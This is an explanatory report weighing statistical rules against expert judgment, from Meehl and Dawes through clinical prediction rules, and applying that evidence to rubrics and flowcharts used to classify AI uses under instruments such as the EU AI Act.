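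The exact weights also matter less than people expect. Suppose one person counts the first of two inputs double and another counts the second double. Their scores still correlate 0.80 if the inputs are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if the inputs correlate 0.5. Getting the weights somewhat wrong therefore does little harm, whereas fitting them to too few cases can do more. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per input to do better than equal ones. They did better in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients for 11 test scores, and worse in the Illinois study, which had 90 students for 10 measures.

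Experts still have to decide which inputs belong in the formula and whether each one raises or lowers the score, and they often supply the values too. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own codings did predict survival. Dawes considers this typical because he thinks people are good at picking out and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it.

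### Splitting a judge's accuracy into parts

The lens model can show where experts lose accuracy. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to describe perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to expert judgment in 1955. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that a judge cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, which act as a lens. Hammond had ten clinical psychologists judge the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's judgments and the patients' tested IQs was 0.47.

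One weighted sum of the cues can approximate the outcome, and another can approximate the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two separates the judge's skill from the difficulty of the task. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the relation as

*accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)*

where every term is a correlation:

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcome.
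- Re, the predictability of the task, is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
- G, the match, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights lead to nearly the same ranking as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over, the part of the outcome that the first misses and the part of the verdicts that the second misses.

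Suppose a recruiter rates applicants from their test scores, experience and interview marks, with G at 0.95, Re at 0.6 and Rs at 0.75. If C is 0, the second half of the equation drops out, and the recruiter's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.43.

A weighted sum that imitates the recruiter applies the same weights to everyone, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model bootstrapping. The best possible weights would reach 0.60, so the recruiter's slightly wrong weights lower accuracy by 0.03, while treating similar applicants differently lowers it by another 0.14. The formula removes the larger loss, so it can predict better than the recruiter even though it is built entirely from the recruiter's past verdicts.

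The recruiter can make up the difference only through C. To draw level, the second half of the equation has to supply the missing 0.14:

*C = G·Re·(1 − Rs) ÷ (√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)) = 0.1425 ÷ (0.80 × 0.66) ≈ 0.27*

C measures skill that the formula misses. Suppose an applicant did badly on the test after a night shift, and the recruiter notices this, marks the applicant up and turns out to be right. Departing from the usual weights lowers Rs, just as the recruiter's own tiredness or bad mood would. But this departure also raises C, because it lines up with the part of the outcome that the weighted sum could not predict. A judge's departures therefore don't automatically count as mistakes in the model, and researchers can measure how often they help.

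They seem to help only a little, on average. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, including almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas that copied them had an estimated average accuracy of 0.64. C averaged 0.05, which would add less than 0.03 to the recruiter's score.

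By a rough calculation, the copy is hardly more accurate than the judges whom Karelaia and Hogarth class as experts. The experts' averages were 0.17 for C (against 0.03 for novices), 0.68 for G, 0.74 for Re and 0.83 for Rs. Putting these into the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.48 for the expert and 0.50 for the copy. The calculation is rough because putting averages into an equation is not the same as averaging its results. More generally, the formula's lead was smaller when judges had to find or read the cues themselves, when the cues overlapped, and when judges had experience or a chance to learn the task. It was larger when the outcome was predictable and the judges were inconsistent. Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that only a test on new cases can properly establish a copy's accuracy, and their estimates do not come from such tests.

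Small technical choices can change whether a statistical model beats the expert it imitates. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and models fitted to their judgments classified 72 per cent correctly, so Libby reported that this method, called bootstrapping, had failed in this case. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 per cent of the models now beat the officers they imitated. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

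### Doctors against diagnostic rules

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a researcher's running notes on the subject, reports no known case of clinicians reliably outperforming formulas. The notes also record doubts about the decision rules emergency doctors use, and two reviews of medical studies give those doubts some support.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared a statistical rule for diagnosis with clinicians' judgment of the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, from ankle fractures to malaria, and tested the rules only on patients from a different time, place or setting than those used to develop them. For each of 46 comparisons, the review examined how many patients each method judged free of the disease and how many of those patients actually had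 it.

The rule missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 comparisons, and in 9 of these it cleared more patients, which spares people unnecessary tests. It missed a larger proportion in 8 comparisons and a smaller proportion in 2, but in those 2 it also raised more false alarms.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to where each method draws the line between sick and well. One of their studies covered 607 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. When a standard score counted patients as low-risk below 2 points, it caught 79 per cent of the clots and correctly cleared 57 per cent of the patients without one. When it counted patients as low-risk up to 4 points, it caught 59 per cent and correctly cleared 78 per cent. The clinicians caught 54 per cent and correctly cleared 76 per cent. The score looks more cautious than the clinicians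 at the lower cutoff and much like them at the higher one, although it uses the same points in both cases.

Whether a rule or an expert is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with the two rules that allowed and blocked harmful AI uses. In another study, of 8,138 patients, a rule called PERC caught 96 per cent of clots and clinicians caught 71 per cent. But the rule correctly cleared only 25 per cent of the patients without a clot, while clinicians cleared 69 per cent. If everyone who was not cleared had a scan, using the rule would find about 140 more clots but require about 3,300 more scans of people who had none, or roughly 24 for each extra clot. The rule is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks missing a clot is more than about 24 times as bad as a needless scan.

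Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. This doesn't imply that the rules perform better than the studies found, because in many of them researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors judged the patient after collecting data in a structured way, which could include the same items the rule used. Their judgments were therefore closer to structured judgment than to unaided opinion, which may have narrowed the gap between the doctors and the rule. In five more comparisons, the doctors had access to the rule's result, so the rule was compared with a combination of its own result and the doctor's judgment.

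The second review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), covers prognosis, or predicting what will happen to a patient. It found 41 studies that compared statistical models with clinicians, mostly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures how well a method ranks people. The AUC is the probability that, given one randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the method gave the higher risk to the one who died. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss, 0.9 means ranking 90 per cent of such pairs correctly (*Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients*), and 1 is perfect ranking.

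The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Given a hundred pairs of patients, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, a typical model would rank two more pairs correctly than a typical clinician. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. These counts don't support the idea that models usually do better, but they can't establish that the two are equal, because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

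Models did do better on calibration, which is whether outcomes occur as often as predicted. With good calibration, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20 per cent risk have the event. A doctor who doubles every risk still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but only about 10 in 100 of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the event. This matters whenever someone acts on a fixed probability, such as the one-in-ten threshold for refusing an AI use in the earlier example. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues found only four studies that compared calibration, so there is little evidence for this advantage.

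The lens model studies suggest why doctors do about as well as rules when recruiters and admissions committees don't, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation on these reviews. A doctor examining a patient has to find the cues in person, and many of them overlap, as fever and a fast pulse do. Doctors are trained, and some soon learn whether they were right. Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas outperformed people by less under these conditions. A doctor may also notice something the rule leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks, which would raise C.

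Averages can also make it hard to see which clinicians most need a rule. About half of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed did not report how experienced the clinicians were. In an earlier case that Meehl described, 14 counsellors predicted the marks of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two inputs, and three were more accurate, though not significantly. When the weaker counsellors could use the statistical table, they predicted as well as the good ones.

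### What the winning rules had in common

The successful formulas had some advantages that anyone applying the finding to AI uses, or to anything else, needs to look for in their own case. The most obvious is that someone eventually recorded the outcomes. Students got their grades, firms went bankrupt or survived, and a scan found a clot or did not. Without such records, nobody could have fitted weights to the outcomes or known whether the formulas or the experts predicted better.

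The Oregon figures describe only applicants the committee had admitted, because a university cannot observe how the applicants it rejected would have done. Critics also told Dawes that grades and diagnoses were shallow, short-term outcomes. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that in 25 years the critics had not produced a case where experts did better on some deeper outcome. This is a fair answer, but it is not evidence about long-term outcomes, which the studies mostly did not measure.

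The researchers also had many past cases of the same kind. Burgess had 1,000 paroles, and the largest embolism studies had about 8,000 patients each. When there are few cases, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research or from the pooled opinions of several experts. Another option is to weight all inputs equally. But somebody still has to know which inputs matter and whether each is a good or bad sign. This knowledge can go out of date, although Kuncel and colleagues think the danger is small in hiring. What makes a good manager has changed little in decades, and a formula still works when the importance of its inputs changes, unless a good sign becomes a bad one. They say researchers have never observed such a reversal.

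Each case also had the same inputs in the same form. Every Oregon applicant had a test score, a grade average and a college whose selectivity Dawes could look up. In most comparisons that favour formulas, the experts and the formulas both work from facts that someone could code in advance. These comparisons provide much weaker evidence about cases where the decisive fact is something nobody had thought to ask for.

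Dawes was willing to use formulas even when no outcome had been recorded, and described how the Denver police chose a bullet in 1974. The police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they thought more likely to stop an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these caused worse injuries, and each side found its own ballistics experts. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on the three resulting criteria: how well it stopped a person from shooting back, how likely it was to injure seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders.

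The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three criteria equally. The formula picked a bullet that rated higher than the standard one for stopping power and lower for injury, and the city council accepted it. These were expert ratings, not a record of later shootings. Dawes notes in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. Having the city say what it wanted from a bullet and the experts say what each bullet did probably helped settle the dispute more than the equal weights did.

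## Does the finding apply to whether an AI use is acceptable?

Deciding whether an AI use is acceptable is more like choosing Denver's bullets than predicting a student's marks. Part of the decision is a forecast, such as how often an essay scorer will misjudge an applicant, and studies comparing formulas with experts are relevant to that part. But the decision also depends on what people value, and no later event will show whether a formula or a committee got that part right.

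### The conditions behind Meehl's result

Recht uses a standard argument from decision theory to explain why formulas so seldom do worse than human judgment. Suppose an organisation groups together all the proposals that give the same answers on a questionnaire. If wrongly allowing a use is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, as assumed earlier, refusing the whole group is better on average when more than one in ten of its uses would do serious harm, and allowing the whole group is better when fewer would. A committee that sees only the same answers, and allows some of these uses but not others, can't beat the better of the two policies except by luck.

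The same reasoning holds however the errors are weighted against each other, so the best procedure is always a rule. Recht calls the contest a rigged game because agreeing to score decisions by their average already favours statistics. But the argument works only under certain conditions, and decisions about AI uses meet some of them better than others.

The choice between full and light review meets the first condition because it has a short list of possible answers. But Meehl's questions were also about what one action would do to one person, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. An essay scorer affects thousands of applicants in different ways. It may bring the awards forward by six weeks, misjudge forty people, and teach next year's applicants to write for a machine. Someone has to decide which of these effects count as serious harm before *q* has a clear meaning.

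The formula and the expert must also have the same information, and it must be machine-readable. Written questionnaire answers meet this condition, and Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed health records, which greatly expands the range of machine-readable information. But a committee can ask the foundation's readers how they actually use the scores, and what they admit may never be recorded on the form.

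The method of scoring has to be settled in advance. Employers mostly agree on what a good employee does, but the ratio of nine to one is open to dispute, and changing it can change the verdict. If 8 per cent of the uses in a group would do serious harm, the group is allowed at nine to one, where the threshold is one in ten, but refused at fifteen to one, where the threshold is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent.

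Finally, the finding applies only if past outcomes were recorded and new cases resemble old ones. Nobody can estimate *q* without a record of which uses did harm, and the publishers of the Canadian and American instruments do not report having one. Recht says that if new cases turn out completely differently from old ones, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them.

An organisation without such a record could still follow Dawes and weight the relevant factors equally, which requires only agreement on whether each one counts for or against a use. Agreement is easy on many factors. For example, nobody thinks that more errors make an essay scorer more acceptable. It is harder on others, such as how much discretion the tool takes away from human readers. Applicants who want a person to hear their story will see that as a loss, while those who distrust the readers will see it as a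 gain, so any set of weights will favour one group over the other.

### What evidence can settle

Most questions about the acceptability of the essay tool have a part that evidence can settle and a part that someone has to choose.

| | Evidence can show | Someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | How often the tool's score differs from an experienced panel's by more than two points | Whether overlooking a strong applicant is worse than funding a weaker one |
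| Who is harmed | Whether errors are more common for applicants writing in a second language | How large a gap between groups is tolerable |
| Undoing harm | How many successful appeals come before the money has gone | Whether a right of appeal makes up for a mistake |
| Consent | How many applicants object when asked | Whether the foundation needs their agreement or only has to inform them |

Formulas could be expected to help with the forecasts in the middle column. But even these forecasts depend on earlier choices about what to measure, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. They examine the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. A developer has to choose a performance measure, decide how to balance it against other measures, pick the test data, and set a passing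 mark.

Suppose 3,000 people apply to the foundation and 60 deserve an award. A tool that recommends nobody is right about 2,940 applicants, or 98 per cent. A tool that finds 50 of the 60 and wrongly recommends 200 others is right about 2,790, or 93 per cent. The useless tool scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally and deserving applicants are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about an app that claims 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer so rare in the general population that an app that always gave a negative result could score about as well.

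The test data can hide a tool's errors as much as the measure does. If 100 of the 3,000 applicants write in a second language, and the tool misjudges 20 per cent of them but only 4 per cent of everyone else, its overall error rate is 4.5 per cent. Nobody would notice the problem unless results were reported separately for each group, as the Act's documentation rules require. Setting the passing mark also means deciding whether the tool should match the average reader or the best one, which may depend on whether it replaces a reader or only assists one.

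Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a fixed factor, as a nine-to-one ratio does, assumes that the two harms can be weighed on one scale. In medicine, this may mean weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which many people reject. The foundation's case is milder, but the foundation would still have to decide how many weeks of delay are as bad as one lost scholarship.

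### Where the public splits

Surveys suggest how much each part contributes to disagreement about AI uses. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people of varied backgrounds online. One group considered AI in five jobs: lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer, and interviewer who decides eligibility for government programmes. The other considered five personal health uses: medical advice, a lifestyle coach, summaries of health research, a meal planner, and suggestions for healthier food. For each use, participants said whether it should be developed, whether they would use it, how confident they were, why, and what would change their minds.

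A yes counted as 1 and a no as −1. The AI lawyer averaged 0.04 on whether it should be developed, which means that about 52 per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no. The AI telemarketer averaged −0.08 on whether people would use it, or about 46 per cent yes. Participants' average confidence in this answer was 4.14 out of 5, so they were divided rather than indifferent. By the same conversion, about 38 per cent wanted an AI teacher developed, 83 per cent an IT specialist and 93 per cent a meal planner.

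Among the five health uses, the share of people who wanted a use developed fell by about five or six percentage points with each step up the EU's risk levels, as Mun and colleagues assigned them. Five uses from one field are too few to show that the EU's levels track public opinion in general.

Mun and colleagues also sorted the participants' reasons, using a language model that they checked against 100 answers coded by people. Most participants weighed costs and benefits, including 91 per cent for the IT specialist and 93 per cent for the meal planner. Participants appealed to a rule or principle, such as that children need a human teacher, most often for the two uses whose development had the least support (30 per cent for the teacher and 22 per cent for the lawyer).

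When asked what would change their minds, 53 per cent of participants mentioned how well the system worked, and 42 per cent mentioned effects on society such as lost jobs. Some of these conditions are forecasts that evidence could confirm or refute. But evidence about accuracy would not change the mind of the participant who wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary".

A Harvard Business School survey by Simon Friis and James Riley distinguishes worries about AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which don't (abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026). It asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. They accepted automation for about 30 per cent of the occupations today, and for 58 per cent if AI did the work better and more cheaply than people, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit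 of our consent to automation lie?* That leaves 42 per cent that they would still refuse to automate, about three-fifths of those they refuse today. People may react differently to a real system than to an imagined one, but the survey suggests that much of the opposition would remain even with perfect forecasts.

A few simple judgments nevertheless predict average opinion well. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to rate 12 uses each from a set of 100. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the uses' average acceptability ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent, so a questionnaire limited to those two would miss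 much of what people object to.

For uses by organisations, the fitted formula was

*acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable*

where each quality is the share of people who ticked it. Suppose half of the public consider the essay scorer risky, 60 per cent beneficial, 20 per cent dishonest, 40 per cent unnatural, and half think it reduces accountability. The formula gives 3.7, slightly below the neutral point of 4. If only 20 per cent found it unnatural, the result would be 4.3, slightly above.

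The foundation could use such a formula to anticipate complaints, but it predicts what people on average will accept, not whether they are right to accept it. Individual ratings are also much less predictable. Differences between the uses accounted for only 37 per cent of their variation, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise, which a single survey can't separate. The 91 per cent may also be inflated because people who dislike a use tick more of its bad qualities. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving supporters and opponents of each use equal weight, the five qualities predicted 47 per cent.

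### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Expertise does not necessarily remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists made structured judgments. They trained together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI.

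The raters agreed poorly on every factor. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. On the limits of an AI, the raters agreed less than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20). They also disagreed more about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

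Much of this disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how well they set out the limits of an AI. A second gave 170 replies a 4 on this factor, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The third worried more that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never seek help.

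Each of these is a coherent view of what a chatbot should do for someone in distress, and Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have removed the differences. However, three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, and none of them rated the same reply twice, so the study doesn't show how consistent each one's ratings would have been. Ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm also correlated 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists often judged a reply's overall risk and based both scores on that.

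### Noise and principle

The psychiatrists' ratings probably contain both noise and disagreement about principles, and a decision rule affects the two differently. If the foundation's committee approves a tool on Monday that it would have refused on Thursday, nobody has a reason to defend the difference, so nothing is lost when a rule removes it. But suppose one member always votes against machines that read personal essays, while another thinks a human second reader solves the problem. A rule can then produce a consistent verdict only if it is based on one of their views. The foundation's questionnaire reflects the second member's view, because it subtracts two points when a person reads each essay independently.

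Jafari and colleagues call averaging the psychiatrists' ratings a policy choice, because a 4 and a 2 produce a 3, a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. A rule that every reply must disclose it comes from an AI would probably bring the raters close to full agreement, but only by adopting the strict psychiatrist's view. Users with no other support might find the constant reminders alienating. Under the lenient view, some users might mistake a chatbot for a therapist.

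An organisation can tell the two kinds of variation apart by giving the same people the same cases twice, some weeks apart, with the details disguised. If a person's verdict on a case changes, that variation is noise. If two people repeat their own verdicts but still differ from each other, the organisation should ask them for reasons before it writes a rule. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the most contested cases to human review, so that a rule decides only the cases on which people broadly agree. The rule then has to take sides less often, though someone must still decide the contested cases.

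### When a rule is worth its cost

Even an uncontroversial rule may not be worth writing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules with standards in economic terms. A rule's content is fixed before people act, while a standard's is decided afterwards, when someone applies it. "Any tool that scores applicants needs a full review" is a rule, while "use AI only in ways that are fair to applicants" is a standard. A rule takes more effort to write because its author has to work out the answers in advance, but a standard takes more effort to apply because each person who acts under it, and each official who judges them, has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore worth writing when similar cases are frequent.

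Suppose the foundation needs 120 hours to write its questionnaire and 8 to write a general standard. Under the standard, five committee members each spend three hours on every proposal, or 15 hours in all. With the questionnaire, a proposal takes one hour. The questionnaire takes 112 more hours to write and saves 14 hours per proposal, so it breaks even at eight proposals. If the foundation has to rewrite the questionnaire every year, it needs eight proposals a year to break even.

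Kaplow also considers how rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover. If such mistakes in the questionnaire's cruder verdicts do damage equivalent to five hours of staff time per proposal, the saving falls to nine hours and the foundation needs 13 proposals to break even. If the damage is equivalent to more than 14 hours, the questionnaire is never worthwhile. A federal department with hundreds of similar uses can easily justify a rule for chatbots that answer questions about opening hours, but it can hardly justify one for a proposal it will see only once.

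Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex ones. People who call rules crude are often objecting to simple rules. Canada's 106 questions form a complex rule, and "be fair to applicants" is a very simple standard. Real instruments also mix rules and standards. OMB's list of fifteen categories is like a rule, but officials settle much of what "principal basis" means only when they apply it to a particular workflow. The same is true of the EU's "appropriate level of accuracy".

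### The case for judging each use afresh

The best argument for case-by-case judgment holds even if experts forecast no better than rules. Recht accepts that statistical rules do at least as well on the questions Meehl posed, but objects to turning every decision into such a question. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the scoring leaves out, and a person affected by a decision cares about their own case, not the average. People who rely on rules may also lose expertise by deferring to an app, or become complacent because following a procedure is drudgery.

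For AI uses, this argument is strongest where people disagree on principle. A committee can hear from applicants, learn that they are troubled by something nobody had listed, and change the tool instead of classifying it. It can also give an outvoted member reasons that fit the case. A rule settles the same disagreement once for everyone, perhaps without anyone noticing, because a score on a questionnaire doesn't look like a moral position.

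A committee's values still determine its verdicts when nobody states them. Suppose a committee allows a tool that it thinks has a 15 per cent chance of doing serious harm. If it is minimising the average loss from its mistakes, it must consider wrongly allowing a use less than 5.7 times as bad as wrongly refusing one (0.85 ÷ 0.15). A month later it refuses a tool with a 5 per cent chance of similar harm, so it must now consider wrongly allowing a use more than 19 times as bad (0.95 ÷ 0.05). No single ratio fits both decisions, and the people behind the refused proposal have no way of finding this out. If the committee had written down a ratio of nine to one, they could at least see it and argue for another.

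The committee might answer that the cases were different, because applicants to the first scheme could appeal and applicants to the second could not. That may be a good reason, but once someone has stated it, the next questionnaire can include a question about appeals. Case-by-case judgment keeps its advantage only for reasons that nobody could have stated before seeing the case, and it is hard to know how common these are while committees record only their votes. If committees also recorded their estimate of the harm, their ratio and their reasons, later committees could follow or reject them, and after fifty such decisions someone could write much of the rule from the records.

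## What happens when people use a flowchart or rubric to classify AI uses?

A rule makes judgments consistent only if the people who apply it answer its questions the same way. Few researchers have checked whether people do this when they classify AI uses. The closest thing to a direct test had 16 participants and used a draft of the EU's AI Act. Other evidence comes from employees trying out a classification tool, analysts sorting hundreds of products, and language models doing the same work.

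### Sixteen people and eight cases

In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues turned the draft Act into a flowchart of 20 questions about the values the Act protects, the system's objective, the field it operates in, and particular uses and technologies. The answers lead to one of four classes: unacceptable risk, which is banned; high risk; limited risk, which brings only duties to tell people about the AI; and minimal risk.

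Seven of the 16 participants had a legal background and nine had a technical one. In a video call, each person classified four short descriptions of AI systems using their own understanding of the Act, then four others using the flowchart. The starting case varied from person to person, so eight people judged each case without the flowchart and eight with it.

Four of the cases were obvious because the Act itself settles them: a spam filter (minimal risk), a chatbot (limited), a system that recognises patients' emotions (high) and remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable). The other four, which earlier writers had found difficult, were a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep them driving, a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment, a system that transcribes speech, and one that estimates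 the risk that someone will reoffend. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, where they could treat the Act's answer as correct.

| | Without flowchart | With flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on obvious cases, legal background | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Correct on obvious cases, technical background | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Correct on obvious cases, everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |
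| Alpha on obvious cases, legal | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Alpha on obvious cases, technical | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Alpha on obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha on hard cases, legal | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Alpha on hard cases, technical | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Alpha on hard cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain in accuracy is two correct answers. If the flowchart made no difference and every answer were equally likely to be right, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about two times in three. Hanif and colleagues remark that accuracy rose more among the lawyers, by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the others. But each group gained one correct answer, and the percentages differ only because the lawyers gave 14 answers and the others 18.

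Participants also always used the flowchart second, after practising on four cases, and practice alone could have added two correct answers. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have affected the results, but still conclude that people without a legal background improve their accuracy considerably. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, Hanif (2023) describes the improvement as slight.

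Even with the flowchart, people got 9 of 32 answers wrong on cases that the Act settles. The law has changed since then, so a flowchart based on the final text might lead to different mistakes.

### Less agreement on the hard cases

Based on the alphas in the table, participants without the flowchart disagreed on the obvious cases 68 per cent as often as chance would predict, and those with it 56 per cent as often. On the hard cases, disagreement was 77 per cent of the chance level without the flowchart and 91 per cent with it. The flowchart therefore seems to have helped people agree where the answer was fairly clear, but on the hard cases people who used it agreed little more than they would have by chance.

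The foundation's essay scorer belongs with the hard cases, given its debatable link to a university.

Hanif and colleagues suggest that lawyers classify by an intuition they largely share, and that working through a set of questions leads them to different answers. Something similar could happen to anyone. Suppose two people read a description of a speech transcription tool. Both think of meeting notes and call it minimal risk. They then use a flowchart and have to decide whether the tool works in a listed field such as law enforcement. One now thinks of police interviews and answers yes, while the other still thinks of meetings and answers no. The description didn't specify who would use the tool, so each person had to guess to answer the flowchart's question.

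Part of the disagreement also comes from the test itself. Hanif and colleagues list the social robot as high or limited risk and the transcription tool as high or minimal risk. Under the final Act, a system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, so two people who classified the robot differently could both have been partly right.

These alphas rest on four cases of each kind, with eight verdicts per case and condition, and Hanif and colleagues give no margin of error. The figures for the separate groups are even less reliable because they rest on fewer verdicts. For example, only two lawyers classified the spam filter with the flowchart. Alpha fell on hard cases in both groups, which is some reason to take the fall seriously, but four different hard cases could have produced a different result.

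### Faster for newcomers, slower for experts

The clearest result was a change in speed. All eight participants who already knew the Act (all seven lawyers and one of the technical people) were slower with the flowchart, and their median time for four cases rose from about three and a half minutes to just over seven. Seven of the eight newcomers were faster, and their median fell from just over seven minutes to about four.

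Practice may explain some of the newcomers' gain, since both groups used the flowchart second. It can't explain why the others slowed down, because practice should have helped them too. People who know the law apparently recognise the answer to most cases without going through the steps, but the flowchart makes them follow them all the same.

For an organisation with few specialists, the most useful comparison is between technical staff with the flowchart and lawyers without it. The technical staff got 12 of 18 obvious cases right and the lawyers got 10 of 14, with alphas of 0.45 and 0.51 respectively. Meehl's weaker counsellors likewise caught up with the good ones once they could use a statistical table. Hanif and colleagues also conclude that newcomers gain the most. The numbers are too small to confirm this, but they are consistent with the hope that rules can save specialists' time.

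### Where practitioners get stuck

The participants in Delft judged one-sentence descriptions that researchers had written. Real proposals are messier. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff as they classified systems they worked on. The researchers built a web tool from the Act's final text and had two legal experts check its logic. Eleven employees used the tool while researchers watched, and 67 used it alone while it logged their clicks and the time they took.

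The observed group struggled with the vocabulary from the start. Many found it difficult to say whether their product was an "AI system". The term "safety component" was harder to apply, and it matters more because it can determine whether a system is high-risk. One participant was responsible for software that looks for fights in live video from trains, and it is not obvious whether that makes the train safer in the sense the Act intends. The EU's Machinery Regulation also defines the term differently, so an engineer who knows that law well can apply the wrong definition without noticing. People were also unsure what counted as direct interaction with a person or as synthetic content.

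Users had the most trouble with the question about product law, which required them to know whether one of 20 other EU laws made an outside body assess their product. Few engineers know the scope of even one of these laws that well. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine of those 21 named this one. The problem would matter little to a foundation with an essay scorer, but manufacturers of trains or factory equipment face it with nearly every product.

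The wording of the questions also led some people to misclassify their systems. In the questions on banned practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute this to the drafting of the Act, which describes banned practices by actions and their effects but high-risk systems by their purpose. They also saw that people who were unsure of an answer might choose one and carry on, and the tool then gave them as definite a result as anyone else.

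Definitions and worked examples were the most popular kinds of help, and links to the legal text were the least useful. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire they rated having an expert available above everything else. Schnitzer and colleagues infer that most people don't need an expert for most questions, but that those who do need one badly. Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up questionnaire said they felt confident using the tool without support.

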